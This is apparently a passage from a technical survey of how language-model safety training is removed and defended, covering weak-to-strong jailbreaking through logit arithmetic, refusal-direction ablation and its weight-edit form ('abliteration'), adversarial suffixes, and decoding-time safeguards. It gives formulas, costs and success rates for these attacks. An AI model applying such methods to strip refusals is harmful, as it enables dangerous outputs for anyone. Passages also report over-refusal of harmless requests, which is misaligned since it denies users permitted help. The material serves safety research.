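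Newer safety training could make the contrast more or less effective. If it makes a model differ greatly from its base throughout the response, rather than mainly in the opening words, the contrast will have more tokens to act on. But the per-token approximation may also become less accurate, and harmfulness may peak at a smaller $\alpha$, as it did for the most strongly aligned models in Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiment.

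## Steering a large model with the logits of two small ones

Emulated disalignment contrasts a base model with an aligned version of the same size. The two contrasted models can also be much smaller than the model they steer. Someone can fine-tune a small model to answer harmful questions, compute how this changes its logits, and add the change to the logits of a large aligned model. The arithmetic comes from research on making language models less toxic and more useful, and some recent safeguards use it with the sign reversed.

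### From detoxification to proxy-tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, away from toxic text without retraining it. They fine-tuned one copy on toxic online comments (the anti-expert) and another on non-toxic comments (the expert). At each token they added the difference between the two copies' logits to those of the original model:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

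$z_t$ is the original model's logits, $z_t^{+}$ the expert's and $z_t^{-}$ the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ sets how strong the adjustment is. The adjustment cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic from 52% to 13%. Experts built from the smallest version of GPT-2 did just as well, at 12%. Even training on only about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one GPU, substantially reduced toxicity.

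Liu and colleagues also trained one expert on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. About half of GPT-2's continuations of neutral prompts were positive. A positive $\alpha$ raised the share to 94%, and a negative $\alpha$ with the same two experts lowered it to 4%. They warned that people could also use methods for controlling toxicity to generate hateful text automatically.

Subtraction can also improve ordinary text generation. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a small model's log probabilities from a large model's, because small models are more prone to repeat themselves and drift off topic. The difference alone can favour gibberish, as it did in the four-token example for emulated disalignment. In one case, a nonsense token had a probability of three in a billion under the large model but was about 40,000 times less likely under the small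 one, so it scored far above the sensible words. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token.

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the DExperts equation to chat training and called the method proxy-tuning. They subtracted the logits of the base version of Llama-2-7B from those of its chat version, then added the difference to the logits of the 70-billion-parameter base model. Averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, this closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its official chat version. Toxic continuations fell from 67.4% to zero, the same as for the official version, but accuracy on arithmetic problems rose only from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the official version.

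The terms in the proxy-tuning sum can be grouped in two ways:

$$z_{\text{large base}} + (z_{\text{small chat}} - z_{\text{small base}}) = z_{\text{small chat}} + (z_{\text{large base}} - z_{\text{small base}})$$

The left side adds the small model's chat training to the large model, while the right side adds the effect of larger scale to the small chat model. The method needs only output scores, but needs them at every token. Liu and colleagues also tried it on GPT-3.5, whose interface returned only the top five log probabilities and could not continue a partial reply, so they could shift its choice among four answer options but not steer longer text.

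### How weak-to-strong jailbreaking works

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues used the same arithmetic to remove safety behaviour, in an attack they call weak-to-strong jailbreaking. It combines a strong safe model, which is the target, with a weak safe model and an unsafe version of the weak one. At each step, the attack multiplies the strong model's probability for each token by the ratio of the two weak models' probabilities:

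$$\tilde{P}(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{strong}}(y_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{weak unsafe}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{weak safe}}(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

All three probabilities depend on the question and the reply so far, and $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. The table shows an example with two possible tokens and $\alpha = 1$.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safe model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weak unsafe model | 0.1 | 0.9 |
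| Weak safe model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ratio, unsafe / safe | 0.11 | 9 |
| Strong × ratio | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The strong model's probability of complying rises from 10% to 90%. This exactly matches the weak unsafe model because the two safe models have the same probabilities, which cancel out. If the strong model had a 0.99 probability of refusing and 0.01 of complying, the same ratio would raise compliance only to 45%. Doubling $\alpha$ to 2 squares the ratio and raises compliance to 98.5%. An attacker can therefore offset firmer refusals by increasing $\alpha$, at least until the text starts to break down.

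To make the unsafe model, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 100 harmful questions with answers. The attacker still needs harmful training data, but trains a model only a tenth the size of the largest target. Running two models of that size alongside a 70-billion-parameter target adds about 20% to the computation.

### Why the small models' influence fades

A small model's answers draw on less knowledge than a large one's, so an attack that only copied them would add little risk. Zhao and colleagues argue that the small models matter mainly at the start of a reply, because the predictions of safe and unsafe models differ most there and converge later.

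When the two small models agree, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the formula leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose that, fifty tokens into a harmful answer, both small models give two candidate words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, while the large model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The combined probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, so the large model alone determines the choice. In practice the small models never agree perfectly, so they still have some influence throughout the reply.

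Zhao and colleagues compare the attack to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. They cite an earlier result in which forcing Llama-2 to begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time. A small unsafe model can instead fit the opening to the question, and can steer the large model again if it starts to revert to refusing.

The evidence that the large model supplies the content is less direct. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, from 1 to 5. The unsafe 7B model averaged 3.47 on its own, while the 13B and 70B targets averaged 3.84 and 4.07 under attack. This rise with size fits the argument, but the researchers set $\alpha$ above 1 for these results. A larger $\alpha$ raised harm scores by itself, so amplification may account for some of the gain over the small model. The correlation between GPT-4's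 ratings and human ratings was also only 0.47, which makes small differences hard to trust.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the small unsafe model's answers share little wording with those of the attacked models. Two samples from a single model would differ in wording too, so this finding adds little.

### Success rates and the choice of guide

Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The table gives success rates on AdvBench as percentages.

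| Target | No attack | Fine-tuned unsafe guide | Untuned base model as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1.3 | 99.4 | 39.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.2 | 99.2 | 35.7 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7 | 99.2 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0 | 100.0 | – |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1 | 100.0 | – |

The two Llama-2 models went from almost always refusing to almost never refusing. With $\alpha$ at 1 they still complied between 96.5% and 98.5% of the time, so the result does not depend on the extra amplification. The last two rows are much weaker evidence, because Vicuna and InternLM rarely refused before the attack. Their answers did become more harmful, though, with GPT-4's average harmfulness rating rising from 3.12 to 4.23 for Vicuna and from 3.37 to 4.54 for InternLM.

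The guide can be very small. A pruned version of Llama-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned in the same way, led the 70B model to comply with 74.0% of requests. The safe and unsafe copies together had 3.7% as many parameters as the 70B model.

How the attacker makes the guide unsafe matters more than its size. When an untuned 7B base model replaced the fine-tuned one, success fell to less than 40%, about half of what the 1.3B guide achieved. The two-token example suggests why, since a base model that is equally likely to refuse or comply would raise the strong model's compliance to 50%, not 90%. The strong version of the attack therefore needs a small model fine-tuned on harmful answers.

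*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) interprets weak-to-strong jailbreaking as an attempt to estimate the large model's distribution before alignment, which would make the attack's goal to remove alignment rather than reverse it. A fine-tuned guide could in principle reverse alignment by pushing the target past its base model. However, Zhao and colleagues' main comparisons leave out the large base models, so their results establish only that the attack removes alignment.

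The attack also worked beyond Llama-2 and beyond English. On 200 questions translated into French, it raised the success rate for Llama-2-13B from 38% to 95%. Llama 3 70B, the newest target, released in 2024, complied with over 95% of the 100 harmful questions in MaliciousInstruct. Zhao and colleagues left closed models for future work because the attack needs output logits.

The formula requires all three models to share a vocabulary, which usually limits an attacker to guides from the target's family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this limit for proxy-tuning by combining the models' predictions over bytes instead of tokens. Chat and base versions of OLMo2-1B steered Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from another developer, and the steered model outperformed both the unsteered Llama model and the small chat model. The purpose was benign, but the same technique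 would let an attacker choose from a wider range of guides.

### Would deeper alignment help?

If the weakness lies in the opening words, training that affects the rest of the reply should make a model more robust. Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training rarely affects what comes after the opening. People who write example responses do not start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so training never penalizes how it would continue.

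Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. Its predictions then differed more from the base model's later in the answer. When the researchers prefilled between 5 and 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time and the retrained one 3% to 4.5%. Retraining slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older model on a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

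Qi and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong jailbreaking on this model, but the formula suggests that the outcome would depend on the small models. Suppose that, midway through a harmful answer, a deeply aligned large model switches to a refusal with probability 0.8. If both small models refuse with probability 0.05, their ratio is 1 and the large model still refuses 80% of the time. But if the small safe model has had the same deep training and refuses with probability 0.8, while the unsafe one stays at 0.05, the ratio lowers the large model's chance of refusing to 5%. Deepening the alignment of a whole model family could therefore make the attack more effective.

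Later work has moved the safety decision to other positions. A model trained with *ShallowDefend* makes the decision before it replies. When researchers overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, although the training also made the reply itself more robust. The decision could therefore become a new target for logit arithmetic, which can change a single token as easily as an opening phrase.

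According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signs that a text is harmful become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. They are easiest to detect when the software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a system can use them to stop the answer partway. Late tokens may therefore look alike in aligned and base models even when the aligned model's activations still indicate harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites evidence that safety behaviour is also concentrated in small parts of the network. One study traced it to 50 attention heads in Llama models, and another attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons.

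Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler defence. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-13B-Chat less likely to produce the answers to 200 harmful questions, training it for 100 steps. Its accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell by less than one percentage point. Success rates fell by 20 to 40 points for attacks that vary the sampling settings, but only by 5 to 10 points for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Since weak-to-strong jailbreaking started at about 99%, it would still succeed roughly nine times in ten. The paper's introduction gives a reduction of 20%, which does not match the figure for this attack.

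### The same arithmetic as a safeguard

An operator can use logit arithmetic to make a model safer by subtracting the predictions of an unsafe model or adding those of a safe one. This helps users of a hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without this adjustment.

The unsafe guide in Zhao and colleagues' attack can also serve as the anti-expert for defense. In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on harmful answers. For each token, they took the higher of this model's probability and the target model's, then subtracted a multiple of the result from the target's distribution. On AdvBench, this reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's harmful answers from 20.0% to 1.9%. Also adding a vector to the model's activations gave 2.7%, but did better than subtraction alone on most of the other datasets.

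A separate unsafe model is unnecessary if the base model is available. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* finds the tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does and lowers their logits in proportion to the difference:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\,(z_{\text{base}} - z_{\text{aligned}})$$

This is close to the reverse of emulated disalignment. It pushes the output past the aligned model, away from the base model, but penalises only tokens that the base model favours. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of attacks that prefilled four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. Most of the penalised tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the method does not work by blocking a list of dangerous terms. Because it requires running two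 models of the same size at every step, the researchers went on to build the correction into training.

Smaller guides reduce this cost. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples and used it to guide Llama-2-13B-chat. Their formula mixes probabilities instead of multiplying ratios:

$$P_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(P_{\text{small}} - P_{\text{large}})$$

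With $\alpha$ at 0.5, this is the plain average of the two models. A constant mix with enough weight on the small model to make the output safe also made the combined system less capable. Wang and colleagues therefore let the small model draft several tokens at a time and tracked how often the combined system accepted them. Frequent rejection suggests a harmful request, and the system then gives the small model more weight. After a harmful prefix of 20 tokens, attackers' success rate against the large model fell from 32.4% to 5.5%. Generation took 29% less time because the large model can check several drafted tokens at once. However, accuracy on arithmetic problems dropped from 32.3% to 26.5%, so the switching did not fully preserve the model's abilities.

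Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extended the approach to models with different vocabularies. Their system, AlignBeam, converts the likely next tokens of a small safe model into text and then into the target model's tokens before mixing the probabilities. It generates three candidate replies, and a small judge model picks the safest. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to guide five models with seven or eight billion parameters, three of which had lost much of their safety alignment through training in medicine, finance or mathematics. The average refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 38.1% to 91.5%.

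Most of the gain came from the first few words, as expected from the work on shallow alignment. For the base model Llama-3.1-8B, mixing only the first three steps raised refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%. The mathematics model needed mixing for more steps because it would otherwise refuse and then answer anyway.

Two of their comparisons make the result less impressive. Forcing Llama-3.1-8B to begin with a refusal gave 97.7% on AdvBench, against 94.4% for AlignBeam, and the model refused only slightly more harmless requests than it did with AlignBeam. When an unaligned model of the same size replaced the safe guide, refusal rates on harmful requests were still between about 25% and 52%, so much of the improvement came from choosing among several candidates. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborately disguised requests, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%. On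 XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 5.6% to 40.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the target taking on the small model's tendency to refuse along with its caution.

Some methods get the contrast from a single model by giving it two prompts. *TERM* (2026) still uses two of these methods from 2024, ROSE and Self-CD, as baselines. ROSE prompts the model to behave badly and suppresses the resulting predictions. Self-CD compares the model's predictions with and without an emphasis on safety in the prompt, and uses the difference to reduce refusals of harmless questions. Operators therefore have legitimate reasons to make a model more or less cautious.

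## Removing refusal by subtracting a direction from activations

Most logit arithmetic needs at least one other model for contrast. Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals using only the model and two lists of requests, one harmful and one harmless. They compare the model's activations on the two lists, extract one vector from the difference, and remove its contribution while the model runs.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post, describes a project that began as an attempt to understand refusal. The researchers first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads that make a model refuse, but found only a rough outline. They then tried a coarser hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce the same internal signal and that this signal makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the signal should block refusals, and injecting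 it should cause them.

### Finding the direction

The researchers run the model on both lists and record its activations at the end of each request, just before the reply begins. For layer $l$, let $\mu^{(l)}$ be the average activation over the harmful requests and $\nu^{(l)}$ the average over the harmless ones. The difference in means is

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)} - \nu^{(l)}, \qquad \hat{r}^{(l)} = \frac{r^{(l)}}{\lVert r^{(l)} \rVert}$$

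Averaging cancels most of what varies between requests, such as the topic, and keeps what differs consistently between the lists. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, so it gives only the direction.

The calculation produces a candidate direction for every layer at each of several token positions. Arditi and colleagues tried all the candidates on a validation set, chose one per model, and tested it on separate requests. The separate test matters because the best of many candidates usually looks better than it is on the requests used to choose it.

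The difference in means seems to capture most of how the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ. The axis along which the activations varied most was enough by itself to separate the two groups, and from a certain layer onwards it coincided with the difference in means.

### Deleting the direction and adding it

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$:

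$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

The number $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$. If activations had two dimensions instead of thousands, with $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 2)$, the component would be $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.6$. Multiplying $\hat{r}$ by 4.6 gives $(2.76, 3.68)$, and subtracting this from $x$ leaves $(2.24, -1.68)$. The new vector has no component along $\hat{r}$, since $0.6 \times 2.24 - 0.8 \times 1.68 = 0$. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token, which prevents later layers from restoring the component.

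To induce refusal, they add the whole vector, $x' = x + r$, at every token but only at the layer $r$ came from. The table shows how the operations change the component along $\hat{r}$, assuming it averages 4.6 for harmful requests and 1.0 for harmless ones, so $r$ has length 3.6.

| Operation | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Adding $r$ | 8.2 | 4.6 |
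| Subtracting $r$ | 1.0 | −2.6 |

Adding $r$ gives a harmless request the component of a typical harmful one, so the model should refuse it. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting $r$ from a harmful request, which gives it the component of a harmless one, stops refusals as ablation does. But subtraction also moves the component of harmless requests to a value that rarely occurs, and it disturbed predictions on ordinary text more than ablation did.

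Setting the component to zero is also arbitrary, because harmless requests in this example average 1.0. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that zero need not be the neutral level of a behaviour, and that typical activations often lie far from the zero vector. Their version removes the component and then adds back the harmless average. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, produced nonsense under plain ablation but coherent answers with this correction. They did not see this failure in Llama 2, so zero may be close enough to neutral in many ordinary chat models.

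### Why the two tests support a causal claim

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests and still be unrelated to refusal. The difference in means also includes differences in vocabulary and tone between the two kinds of request. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* cites a 2023 case in which Zou and colleagues found a "harmfulness" direction in Vicuna 13B. The direction still classified requests accurately after a jailbreak had made the model stop refusing them, so it did not predict whether the model would refuse.

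Ablation keeps the request the same and changes only the component. If refusals stop, either they depended on that component or the deletion damaged the model too badly for it to produce a sensible refusal. The addition test makes damage an unlikely explanation, because adding the same direction to a harmless request produces a fluent refusal. Addition alone is also inconclusive, since a large enough addition might make a model fall back on stock phrases. Ablation addresses this by showing that ordinary refusals, with nothing added, need the same direction.

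For the April post, the researchers chose each direction only by how well deleting it stopped refusals, so adding it could have failed to cause them. The later paper's selection procedure also screened candidates for whether adding them caused refusals, which makes its addition test a less independent check.

A direction can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones at a layer where deleting it barely affects refusal. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, computed a direction at several layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts spoken input, and deleted each one only at its own layer. They measured the model's tendency to refuse as the log odds of a refusing first token against a complying one. At every layer they tested, the component along the direction was larger for the harmful prompt than for the harmless one in at least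 99.7% of pairs. Yet deleting it at layer 8 lowered the log odds by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 at layer 16, which is enough to take typical odds from about 940 to 1 in favour of refusing to slightly below even. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, and restoring each prompt's original component after the deletion recovered 95% of the lost log odds.

Foo and Lee also found that much of the effect depended on how the prompts were worded. Their harmless prompts came from templates, whereas the harmful ones read like natural commands. When they recomputed the direction using naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. This was still far larger than the effect at layer 8, but the original direction had evidently captured differences in wording as well as harm or refusal.

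Ablation also does not show that a model has lost the information in question. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives the counterexample of a model that stores the same fact in two places and reads only the first. Deleting the first copy ruins the model's performance, although the second copy remains. Similarly, a model whose refusal direction has been ablated may still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it.

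### Results on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, all from 2024 or earlier and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. They scored each reply twice, first by searching for stock refusal phrases and then with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. The second score helps avoid counting a reply as a success when it contains no refusal phrase but nothing harmful either.

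The unmodified models refused nearly all of the requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model and made unsafe answers much more common. Adding the direction made models refuse everyday instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be unethical. The ablated models could still produce a refusal phrase, so they had not simply lost the words for refusing.

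The researchers then tested Llama-2 and Qwen models, with the deletion built into their weights, on a second test set, HarmBench. They ran each edited model with and without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
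| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made little difference to Qwen but a very large difference to Llama-2. Qwen's default prompt is a single sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while Llama-2's is a long paragraph that explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. An edited Llama-2 model can still follow instructions, including an instruction not to answer, and the larger versions may be better at following it. This fits a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues, which the April post cites, that system prompts shift activations along a different direction from the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Deleting the direction that separates those requests would still leave the system prompt able to cause refusals.

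Someone who runs the weights also writes the system prompt, so the right-hand column better indicates what a person misusing the model could obtain. The left-hand column is more relevant to a business that deploys an edited model and keeps a cautious prompt.

Arditi and colleagues estimate that applying the method to a model with 70 billion parameters would cost less than $5. It only requires running the model on a few hundred requests and comparing the candidate directions.

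The strength of the effect varies between models, at least when the direction is deleted from only one layer. Foo and Lee found that this turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% for Ultravox and none for DeSTA, two other speech models. The log odds shifted by a similar amount in all three, but Ultravox and DeSTA were more likely to refuse at the start, which may explain why the shift often failed to change their replies.

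### From a runtime operation to an edited model

Directional ablation looks like something a person must do continuously while the model generates text. In the models Arditi and colleagues studied, it is equivalent to changing the weights once. Every attention and MLP block ends by multiplying some internal vector $t$ by a matrix $W$ and adding the result to the residual stream. Ablating that result gives

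$$Wt - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}Wt = \left(W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W\right)t$$

The matrix in brackets does not depend on the text, so anyone with the weights can compute it in advance and store it in place of $W$.

The two-dimensional example shows the equivalence in numbers. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wt = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

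With $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ as before, the edited matrix and its output are

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} -0.32 & 1.28 \\ 0.24 & -0.96 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W't = \begin{pmatrix} 2.24 \\ -1.68 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ablation produced the same vector. Both columns of $W'$ are perpendicular to $\hat{r}$, so the edited matrix's output has no component along $\hat{r}$ for any input $t$.

The edit must cover everything that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector. The residual stream is the sum of these vectors, so if none of them has a component along $\hat{r}$, neither does the stream. The edited model therefore has the same activations and outputs as the original model under continuous ablation.

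The exact equivalence breaks in some newer architectures because they normalise a block's output after the matrix multiplication and before adding it to the stream. This usually rescales each coordinate by a different learned factor. If the factors were 1 and 0.5, the vector $(2.24, -1.68)$ would become $(2.24, -0.84)$, which has a component of 0.67 along $\hat{r}$. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that part of a deleted direction can reach the residual stream this way. Ablating the stream itself while the model runs would still remove it.

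Practitioners call the weight edit abliteration. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) credits developer Maxime Labonne with popularising the recipe under that name in 2024. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each.

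The equivalence weakens the distinction between using a model in an unusual way and modifying it. A person can work out the intervention as a change to activations and publish it as a set of weights, which others can run with ordinary software at the usual speed without knowing what a residual stream is. The change could also be shared in a much smaller form, since $\hat{r}$ is enough to redo the edit and has only 8,192 numbers for Llama-2 70B. A rule that covered only altered weights or only runtime interventions would therefore miss one of two mathematically equivalent methods. Emulated disalignment has no comparable weight edit, because its correction depends on what a second model predicts at each step.

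The researchers had considered whether to publish. They argued in the April post that people could already undo safety training with cheap fine-tuning, and that every model they tested had a public base version without safety training. Nanda later wrote that they had underestimated demand for a method that was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, but still thought that jailbroken open models would have been available whether or not they published. We can't tell from the large number of abliterated models whether this is right, since nobody knows how many of their users would otherwise have downloaded a fine-tuned one.

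### Adversarial suffixes act on the same direction

An adversarial suffix is a string of apparently meaningless text, usually found by automated search, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when an attacker appends it. Arditi and colleagues compared the effect of one such suffix on activations in Qwen 1.8B with that of random suffixes of the same length, to control for the extra text. The activation at the end of the prompt still pointed strongly along the refusal direction with a random suffix, but its alignment with that direction fell to roughly the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one.

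They then examined the attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. Under the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the harmful instruction to the suffix. The words that would have caused a refusal were still in the prompt, but the heads no longer carried information about them to where the reply begins.

One suffix on one small model is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, but larger studies support the general picture. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 10,000 suffixes generated for each of four models, those that worked on many requests tended to push activations strongly away from the refusal direction. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif,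 2025) reports that effective suffixes in three newer small models dominate the attention at the last few tokens before the reply. Blocking information from the suffix to those tokens consistently made the attacks fail.

These results connect a prompt-based attack with a white-box one, since both reduce the refusal signal. A suffix does so indirectly and only for some requests, whereas ablation sets the signal to zero for all of them. The results also seem to conflict with Zou and colleagues' finding that a harmfulness direction in Vicuna remained readable under a jailbreak. Both findings can be true if a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and the suffix mainly affects the decision.

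### What the direction represents

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* calls $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction for convenience and makes no claim about its meaning. According to the paper, it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something with no human interpretation. These possibilities are hard to tell apart using the interventions, because a model that refuses whatever it takes to be dangerous would stop refusing if it lost either its sense of danger or its disposition to refuse. The researchers also did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

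They also note that their method of extracting the direction was simple and that a better one might isolate it more cleanly. They were unsure whether the finding would hold for larger models or for models with different safety training. On the first point, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal have distinct directions with a substantial common component, so a single difference in means may capture mostly that component. On the second, Young compared older and newer releases in November 2026 and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder.

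### Why ablation is removal and not reversal

Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, and repeating it changes nothing. It therefore has no equivalent of $\alpha$, the setting in emulated disalignment that can take a model past its base version. The refusal direction separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, so deleting it should at most make the model answer everything. The operation does not favour harmful replies to harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe.

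An ablated model could still score as more harmful than its base model when tested only on harmful requests. One reason is that it follows instructions better. Another is that ablation may remove some caution that came from pretraining, along with what safety training added. Arditi and colleagues found that base models, which already refuse some harmful requests, separate harmful from harmless ones along the same direction that ablation removes.

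Arditi and colleagues compared edited chat models with unedited ones, and their results on harmful requests show only that the edited models had stopped refusing. Checking whether a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions is a sharper test of whether its safety alignment has been reversed.

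## Whether refusal lies along one direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that deleting one direction stops most refusals of harmful requests. Researchers have since disputed what this implies about how a model represents refusal. Other directions might work just as well. The deleted direction might also mix things that usually occur together, such as a dangerous topic, a judgement that the request is harmful and the decision to refuse it.

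### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by training instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. Deleting the vector had to make the model answer harmful requests while barely changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

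They then trained several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together and required every positive combination of them to meet the same goals. These combinations form a concept cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane containing $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and everything between them, such as $(0.6, 0.8)$. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, especially in small models. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 with 14 billion parameters, compared with 1,536 with 1.5 billion).

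A cone is compatible with a single mechanism. Suppose a later layer adds up the components along $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 6. The model refuses a harmful request with components of 4 and 4, but deleting either component leaves a sum of 4, so it complies. Both vectors control refusal, yet the later layer uses only the sum, which depends on the activation's component along the single direction $b_1 + b_2$.

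It therefore matters whether the directions act separately, and being perpendicular does not guarantee this. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, deleting $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that layer:

$$r^{\top}\big(x - v\,v^{\top}x\big) = r^{\top}x$$

In later layers, which are nonlinear, the component along one direction can change the component along another. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and the next layer increases the component along $r$ by the amount, if any, that the component along $v$ exceeds 2. The component along $r$ then becomes 3. Removing the component along $v$ first would leave the component along $r$ at 1.

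Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and ran the models on 128 harmful instructions. Deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if deleting either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

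They found several directions that came close to meeting this criterion and still controlled refusal. Each stopped refusals more often than a random vector did, but the later ones worked less well. They produced the training targets by ablating or adding the difference in means, so the search may have favoured directions that imitate that vector's effects.

### Judging harm and refusing

A model might also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence for this. Chat software adds marker tokens after a user's instruction to show where the reply begins. When the researchers removed these markers, models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal partly forms at the markers, after the model has processed the request.

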